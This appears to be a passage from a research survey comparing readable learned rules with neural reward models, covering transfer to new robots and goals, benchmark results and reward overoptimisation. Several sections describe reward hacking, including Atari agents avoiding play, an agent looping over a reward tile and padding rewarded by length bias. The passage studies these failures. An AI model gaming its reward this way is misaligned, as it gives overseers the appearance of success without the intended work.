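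Researchers can also look for patterns in the training data, as Movva and colleagues did using features that can be described in words. But these features describe people's choices, so they don't show which preferences a particular network learned. A reward model predicts those choices better than the features do, so it must use something the features leave out.

Researchers can examine the network itself by training a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity and looking for features that affect the score. If a feature seems to stand for "the light is red", they can suppress it and see whether the score changes. This tests whether the network uses the feature, but the feature's name is still a guess based on examples, and the network's activity may contain criteria that the features don't capture.

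People usually correct a reward model by changing its training data and training it again. This can work well, as it did when Movva and colleagues reversed choices that reflected a dislike of refusals. But tests of the retrained model can only detect side effects on the questions they contain. By contrast, when someone edits the file-deletion rule, a computer can list every combination of predicates whose verdict has changed.

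## How rules and neural reward models carry over to new situations

People can read a learned rule, approve it and still find that it fails when conditions change. Neural reward models can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues give transfer to new environments as a main reason for learning constraints instead of copying behaviour. Four kinds of change matter for the delivery robot:

- **New cases of the same task.** The robot sets off from a different ward.
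- **A new goal.** It has to carry laundry instead of samples.
- **A new body or new dynamics.** The hospital buys a heavier robot that takes longer to stop.
- **Optimisation pressure.** Training pushes the robot towards whatever scores well, including cases that the learned rule or reward model gets wrong.

### Seven tasks with a hidden rule

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides standard tasks for comparing methods that infer constraints. In five of them, a simulated robot must not pass a certain position. The other two simulate a car on a motorway, which must stay below a speed limit in one task and keep its distance from other vehicles in the other.

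The motorway traffic comes from 3,041 scenes of recorded German driving. For the demonstrations, the researchers trained an agent that was given the true rule, and kept only the runs in which it obeyed. They didn't use the recorded drivers' behaviour as demonstrations because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obeyed, so there would be no known constraint to compare a learned one with.

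The benchmark compares four methods, all of which learn the constraint with a neural network. One adds the network's output to the reward as a penalty. Another trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from the agent's own runs. The third is the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, and the fourth learns a distribution over constraints. The table gives the share of 100 test runs that broke the hidden rule:

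| Hidden rule | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot: x at least −3 | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot: x at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum: x at least −0.015 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot: x at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot: x at most 0.5 | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Car: speed at most 40 m/s | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
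| Car: gap at least 20 m | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

A robot can obey a rule by doing very little, so the benchmark also measures the reward earned before the first violation. No method was best on every task. The penalty method had the fewest violations on the motorway, but its average rewards were −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the distribution method. On the walker task, the penalty method never broke the rule but earned a reward of 28, compared with 127 for the maximum-entropy method.

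When the demonstrating car had to obey both motorway rules at once, the learning agents broke them about as often as before but earned much less reward. In other tests, the researchers added violations to the demonstrations or noise to the robots' movements. The learners committed more violations when the demonstrations contained more of them, while most methods tolerated small amounts of noise.

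The benchmark provides little evidence about transfer, because the robot and the goal stay the same after learning. The noise was also present when the methods learned the constraint. The researchers also set the position limits so that an agent unaware of them would tend to break them. Such limits are easier to infer than a ban on a place nobody has a reason to visit, but a new goal can make that kind of ban important.

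### Moving a constraint to another robot

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a learned constraint transfers to other robots. They learned the constraint from the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep its x-coordinate above −3. They then applied it to the same Ant with two legs disabled and to a much simpler robot called Point. Point earned reward for moving in a circle, so both its body and its goal were new.

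With the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method, both robots did as well as a demonstrator and never broke the rule. They never broke it with constraints from two competing methods either, but those constraints banned so much that the robots earned less than one that ignored the rule and had its run cut short when it broke it. One of the competing methods had matched Anwar and colleagues' on the original Ant, so good performance there didn't predict good transfer.

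Most of the numbers in the Ant's state are specific to its body, so to transfer the constraint to the Point robot, Anwar and colleagues trained the network again using only the Ant's x and y position. This left out nearly everything that could tie the constraint to the Ant. In effect, they chose the vocabulary, as a designer of readable rules would. The written rule "keep x above −3" would have applied to the Point robot without retraining.

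Neither this test nor the benchmark includes a readable rule. Most of the evidence on transfer compares neural methods with one another, so it can't show whether readable rules carry over better.

### New objects, new goals and new dynamics

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* compares its method with others, including a simple readable rule. A simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Each method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested with that object and others, sometimes between new start and goal positions. The method that separates the task reward from the constraint succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases.

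The readable rule required every measurement to stay within the range seen in the demonstrations. It did about as well as two neural methods when the start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations, but all three did much worse with new objects. Their constraints probably still contained parts of the original task. In a separate test, competing methods' constraints were strongly correlated with the task reward, while the successful method's were almost independent of it.

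That method needs a person to specify which measurements belong to the goal, such as the positions of the tray and its destination, and it can't represent order. In Cho and colleagues' later tests with rules about order and time, it was one of the methods that broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs in new surroundings.

Baert and colleagues found that their decision-tree rules carried over better to a new robot than to a new task, but only from the car-like robot to the simple one. The simple robot did nearly as well with the car-like robot's rules as with its own. The car-like robot earned 15.1 points with its own rules but only 4.9 with the simple robot's, and was no safer. One possible reason is that the simple robot's rules include limits on speed and acceleration that reflect how that robot moved rather than where the hazards were.

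New dynamics can also expose a mistake in a learned reward. Suppose the learned reward gives the robot 5 extra points for turning left on the ward, towards the lift, and takes away 5 points when it leaves the lift. The two cancel, so the learned reward explains the porter's behaviour as well as the true reward does. If building work makes the left turn lead to the stairs instead, the robot still gets the 5 points but never loses them.

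*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions that rule out such errors. Under one set of conditions, a reward learned from a single expert carries over to small changes in dynamics. Under another, a reward learned from two experts carries over to any change in dynamics, provided the experts share the same reward and their own dynamics differ enough. For example, observing a second porter in a hospital with a different layout could reveal the spurious points. Qadri and colleagues showed a related problem with constraints, which can include states that are dangerous only for the demonstrator's vehicle.

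### Readable and neural methods side by side

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained trees and neural networks on the same preference comparisons. An ordinary decision tree sends each case left or right. Theirs gives a probability of going each way, so gradient descent can adjust the tests. The reward for a state x is an average over the tree's endpoints:

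$$r(x) = \sum_{\ell} P_\ell(x)\, R_\ell$$

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching endpoint ℓ and R_ℓ is the reward there. A person can't easily trace an average over every endpoint, so Kalra and Brown also tested a hard version that returns only the reward at the most probable endpoint.

The table lists the hard version alongside the field's other direct comparisons. For the two Atari video games, which an agent plays from the screen image, the table gives the average of the middle half of the results.

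| Test | Readable | Neural | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Brown: balance a pole on a cart, usual start, out of 200 | 200 | 156 | Readable |
| The same, starting near the edge of the track | 8 | 21 | Both fail |
| Cross a grid of handwritten digits, share of best possible reward | 92.9% | 97.7% | Neural |
| Atari game Breakout, score | 16.6 | 48.9 | Neural |
| Atari game Beam Rider, score | 64.1 | 254.9 | Neural |
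| Cho and colleagues: rules about order in new surroundings, runs that break the rule | at most 63.3% | over 85.9%, with one exception | Readable |
| *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*: carry new objects on a tray | falls sharply | up to 89.1% success | Neural |
| Baert and colleagues: avoid hazards | close to the demonstrator | no satisfactory behaviour | Readable |
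| Sapora and colleagues: follow instructions in many small grid tasks, success rate | 0.92 | 0.31 | Readable |
| The same method on a walking humanoid, score | 5,809 and 5,921 | 6,521 | Neural |
| Ma and colleagues: detect unsafe code, F1 | 0.98 | 0.81 | Readable |
| The same for household robots, F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Readable |
| Xiong and colleagues: choose driving plans, score out of 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 | Readable |
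| Shah, Lisowska and colleagues: find bans on a small grid, error | 0.027 | 0.36 | Readable |
| Findeis and colleagues: predict choices between chatbot answers | 68% | 69% | About equal |
| Movva and colleagues: predict such choices on seven datasets, AUC | 0.672 | 0.766 | Neural |

Counting wins would be misleading, because the methods often had different inputs or amounts of training data. Only three rows describe tests that deliberately changed the situation after learning: the edge of the track, the new surroundings and the new objects. The readable method won one of these tests and lost another, and both it and the network failed the third.

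The inputs seem to explain much of the pattern. Readable methods usually did well when someone had supplied the relevant measurements, such as the distance to a red area. Networks did better with screen images, long lists of joint positions and the many qualities that make people prefer one text to another. The tray is an exception. The readable rule had useful measurements but still did badly because its form was too crude to separate the constraint from the circumstances of the demonstrations.

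### High scores for the wrong reason

The pole-balancing test shows how a reward model can look correct until conditions change. The true reward was 1 point for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Kalra and Brown generated the training runs with random actions, so the pole usually fell long before the cart reached either limit. The preferences between these runs contained little evidence about how the cart's position affected the reward.

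Agents trained with either the tree or the network balanced the pole from the usual start. When the cart started near the limit, they still balanced the pole but didn't stay on the permitted stretch of track. From that start, the network's agents scored 21 and the tree's scored 8, compared with 172 for an agent trained with the true reward. The network's higher score comes from a few lucky runs, since the average over the middle half of runs was 8.8 for the network and 7.9 for the tree.

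The tree was no better than the network in the new situation, but its mistake was visible beforehand. A picture of its three tests showed that it sorted states almost entirely by the angle of the pole, so someone who knew that position mattered could have spotted the mistake without training an agent. To find the network's problem, Kalra and Brown had to train an agent and move the starting point.

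In Breakout, a player earns points by hitting bricks with a ball, which makes the bricks disappear. The tree learned to reward screens with missing bricks, and its rewards showed no sign of depending on the hits themselves. Bricks are usually missing because the agent has hit them, so the agent still played reasonably well. But an agent placed in a half-finished game could earn a high learned reward without hitting anything.

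Kalra and Brown call this causal confusion, a term they take from Tien and colleagues (2023). The same error can arise with chatbot data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) and Chen and colleagues (2026) both reported a link between response length and approval. A reward model trained on such data can predict well which responses are preferred by scoring length, and then reward padding when it is used to train a language model.

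### When an agent optimises the score

An agent that maximises a learned score changes which cases come up. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a very high score to one route in a thousand. A robot that picks routes at random will take a misjudged one 0.1% of the time. If it instead compares 1,000 random routes and takes the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one is misjudged, and so gets chosen, is

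$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The reward model is right 99.9% of the time in both cases, but the search usually chooses a route that the model has misjudged, and comparing more routes makes this more likely.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

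Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can therefore miss the problem. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark from 2025, mostly tests whether a reward model can pick one good answer from four. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*, so there is more room to distinguish them. Its scores also correlate with how well the models select the best of several generated answers. However, choosing among a few answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than training a language model against it for thousands of steps.

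Agents can also exploit mistakes in readable objectives. In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow when the player destroys an enemy ship or loses a life. The tree gave no reward to states with a yellow flash, probably because it associated the flash with losing a life. Agents trained with either the tree or the network moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Kalra and Brown could see the tree's mistake before training agents, but they had to infer it from example screens that the tree sent to its left or right branch.

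Optimisation can also help a program learn a constraint, because it can expose exploits that the demonstrator never uses. Anwar and colleagues cite Russell and Norvig's example of an exploit, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects dust so that it can collect it again. On Anwar and colleagues' lap-driving track, the agent exploited the reward by stepping back and forth over the reward tile. The demonstrator never did this, so the exploit became evidence for a constraint against it. This correction works only while training continues and only for exploits that the agent finds. A later agent that searches harder or has a different goal may find others.

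### Three ways a readable rule breaks

A rule can fail because the vocabulary lacks a predicate it needs. The motorway rules learned by Baert and colleagues have no predicate for "in the left lane". They use the distance to the right-hand edge of the road instead, treating a car as being in one lane between 2.02 and 4.65 metres and in the next between 4.65 and 7.38. On a road with wider lanes, a car could cross one of these thresholds without changing lane and come under different rules. Nobody tested this, but the weakness is easy to see from the thresholds.

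Most comparisons supply the measurements the rule needs. Cho and colleagues, for example, gave every method the measurements that appear in the true rule. Their results show how well a program can combine the right measurements, which is easier than discovering that one is missing.

The examples may also leave out an exception. The same motorway rules require both a minimum speed and a gap of at least 18.83 metres to the car in front. In a traffic jam a car can't obey both, and the rules don't specify which one it should break. A neural classifier can make the same sort of mistake. In Sulc's simulation, one trained only on demonstrations flagged every car that waited on green for a pedestrian. A person can correct a written rule by adding "unless the traffic ahead is slow", if there is a predicate for slow traffic, while correcting the network normally takes new examples or another training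 signal.

The third failure is an agent that follows a rule's wording but not its purpose. Wang and colleagues' agent walked in circles to collect 0.02 points for every step forward. A language model derived that reward from a task description, while the Beam Rider tree came from preferences, so the problem doesn't depend on where the objective came from.

Bans have loopholes too, such as entering the corridor on green and still being there when the light turns red. A porter may rarely have done this, so the recordings wouldn't reveal the loophole. A robot trained for speed has a reason to do it whenever it can.

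### Whether short rules generalise better

Many of the programs in this field prefer short rules, and one argument for this is that short rules are more likely to hold in new cases. There is some mathematics behind it. Suppose a program chooses from H candidate rules and keeps one that correctly classifies N randomly chosen cases. A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N of getting all N right, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any of the H candidates is that bad and still fits is therefore at most H e^(−εN). Setting this to 5% gives

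$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln H + \ln 20}{N}$$

Suppose a program chooses a temporal-logic formula built from four predicates, and the formula fits 100 random cases. If the program chose from the 832 formulas with four symbols, we can be 95% confident that the formula's error rate is at most 9.7%. That limit rises to 22.8% if the program chose from the about 406 million formulas with ten symbols.

The formula depends on the number of candidate rules but not on their length. Short rules get a better guarantee because there are fewer of them. A designer who wrote down 832 long rules before seeing the data would get the same guarantee as with 832 short ones. Any short rule can also be rewritten as a longer one that always gives the same verdicts, so brevity can't be what makes a rule hold in new situations.

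The guarantee also requires labelled cases and assumes that future cases come from the same source. It therefore applies to new runs of the same task but not to a new goal or a new robot, and least of all to an agent that seeks out the rule's mistakes. The pole-balancing tree had only three tests and correctly rewarded the usual runs, but it failed at the edge of the track.

How short a rule is also depends on the vocabulary used to write it. A program can produce a rule about the trainee instead of the porter's real rule only if its vocabulary includes who made each run.

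Experiments offer little direct evidence either way. Baert and colleagues found that deeper trees gave more restrictive rules. Agents with these rules tended to incur lower costs from hazards but risked earning less reward, because the rules could ban harmless behaviour that the demonstrators hadn't shown. This supports keeping trees fairly small, but the study tested each tree on the task it came from and left the effect on transfer to future work.

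Shortening rules by deleting conditions that an agent rarely breaks could make transfer worse. Many of these conditions are false bans, and removing them gives a robot more freedom on its next task. But this method would also delete a real ban on a hospital's outdoor route if the robot had no reason to go outdoors while delivering samples. The shorter rule would still work for samples, but it would wrongly allow the robot to take the outdoor route to the laundry.

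When a rule carries over to new situations, its vocabulary often explains why better than its length does. The Tower of Hanoi rule works for any number of disks because "smaller" means the same thing however many there are. The motorway rule about minimum speed is just as short, but the speed it sets comes from the traffic in one set of recordings, so it may not suit other traffic.
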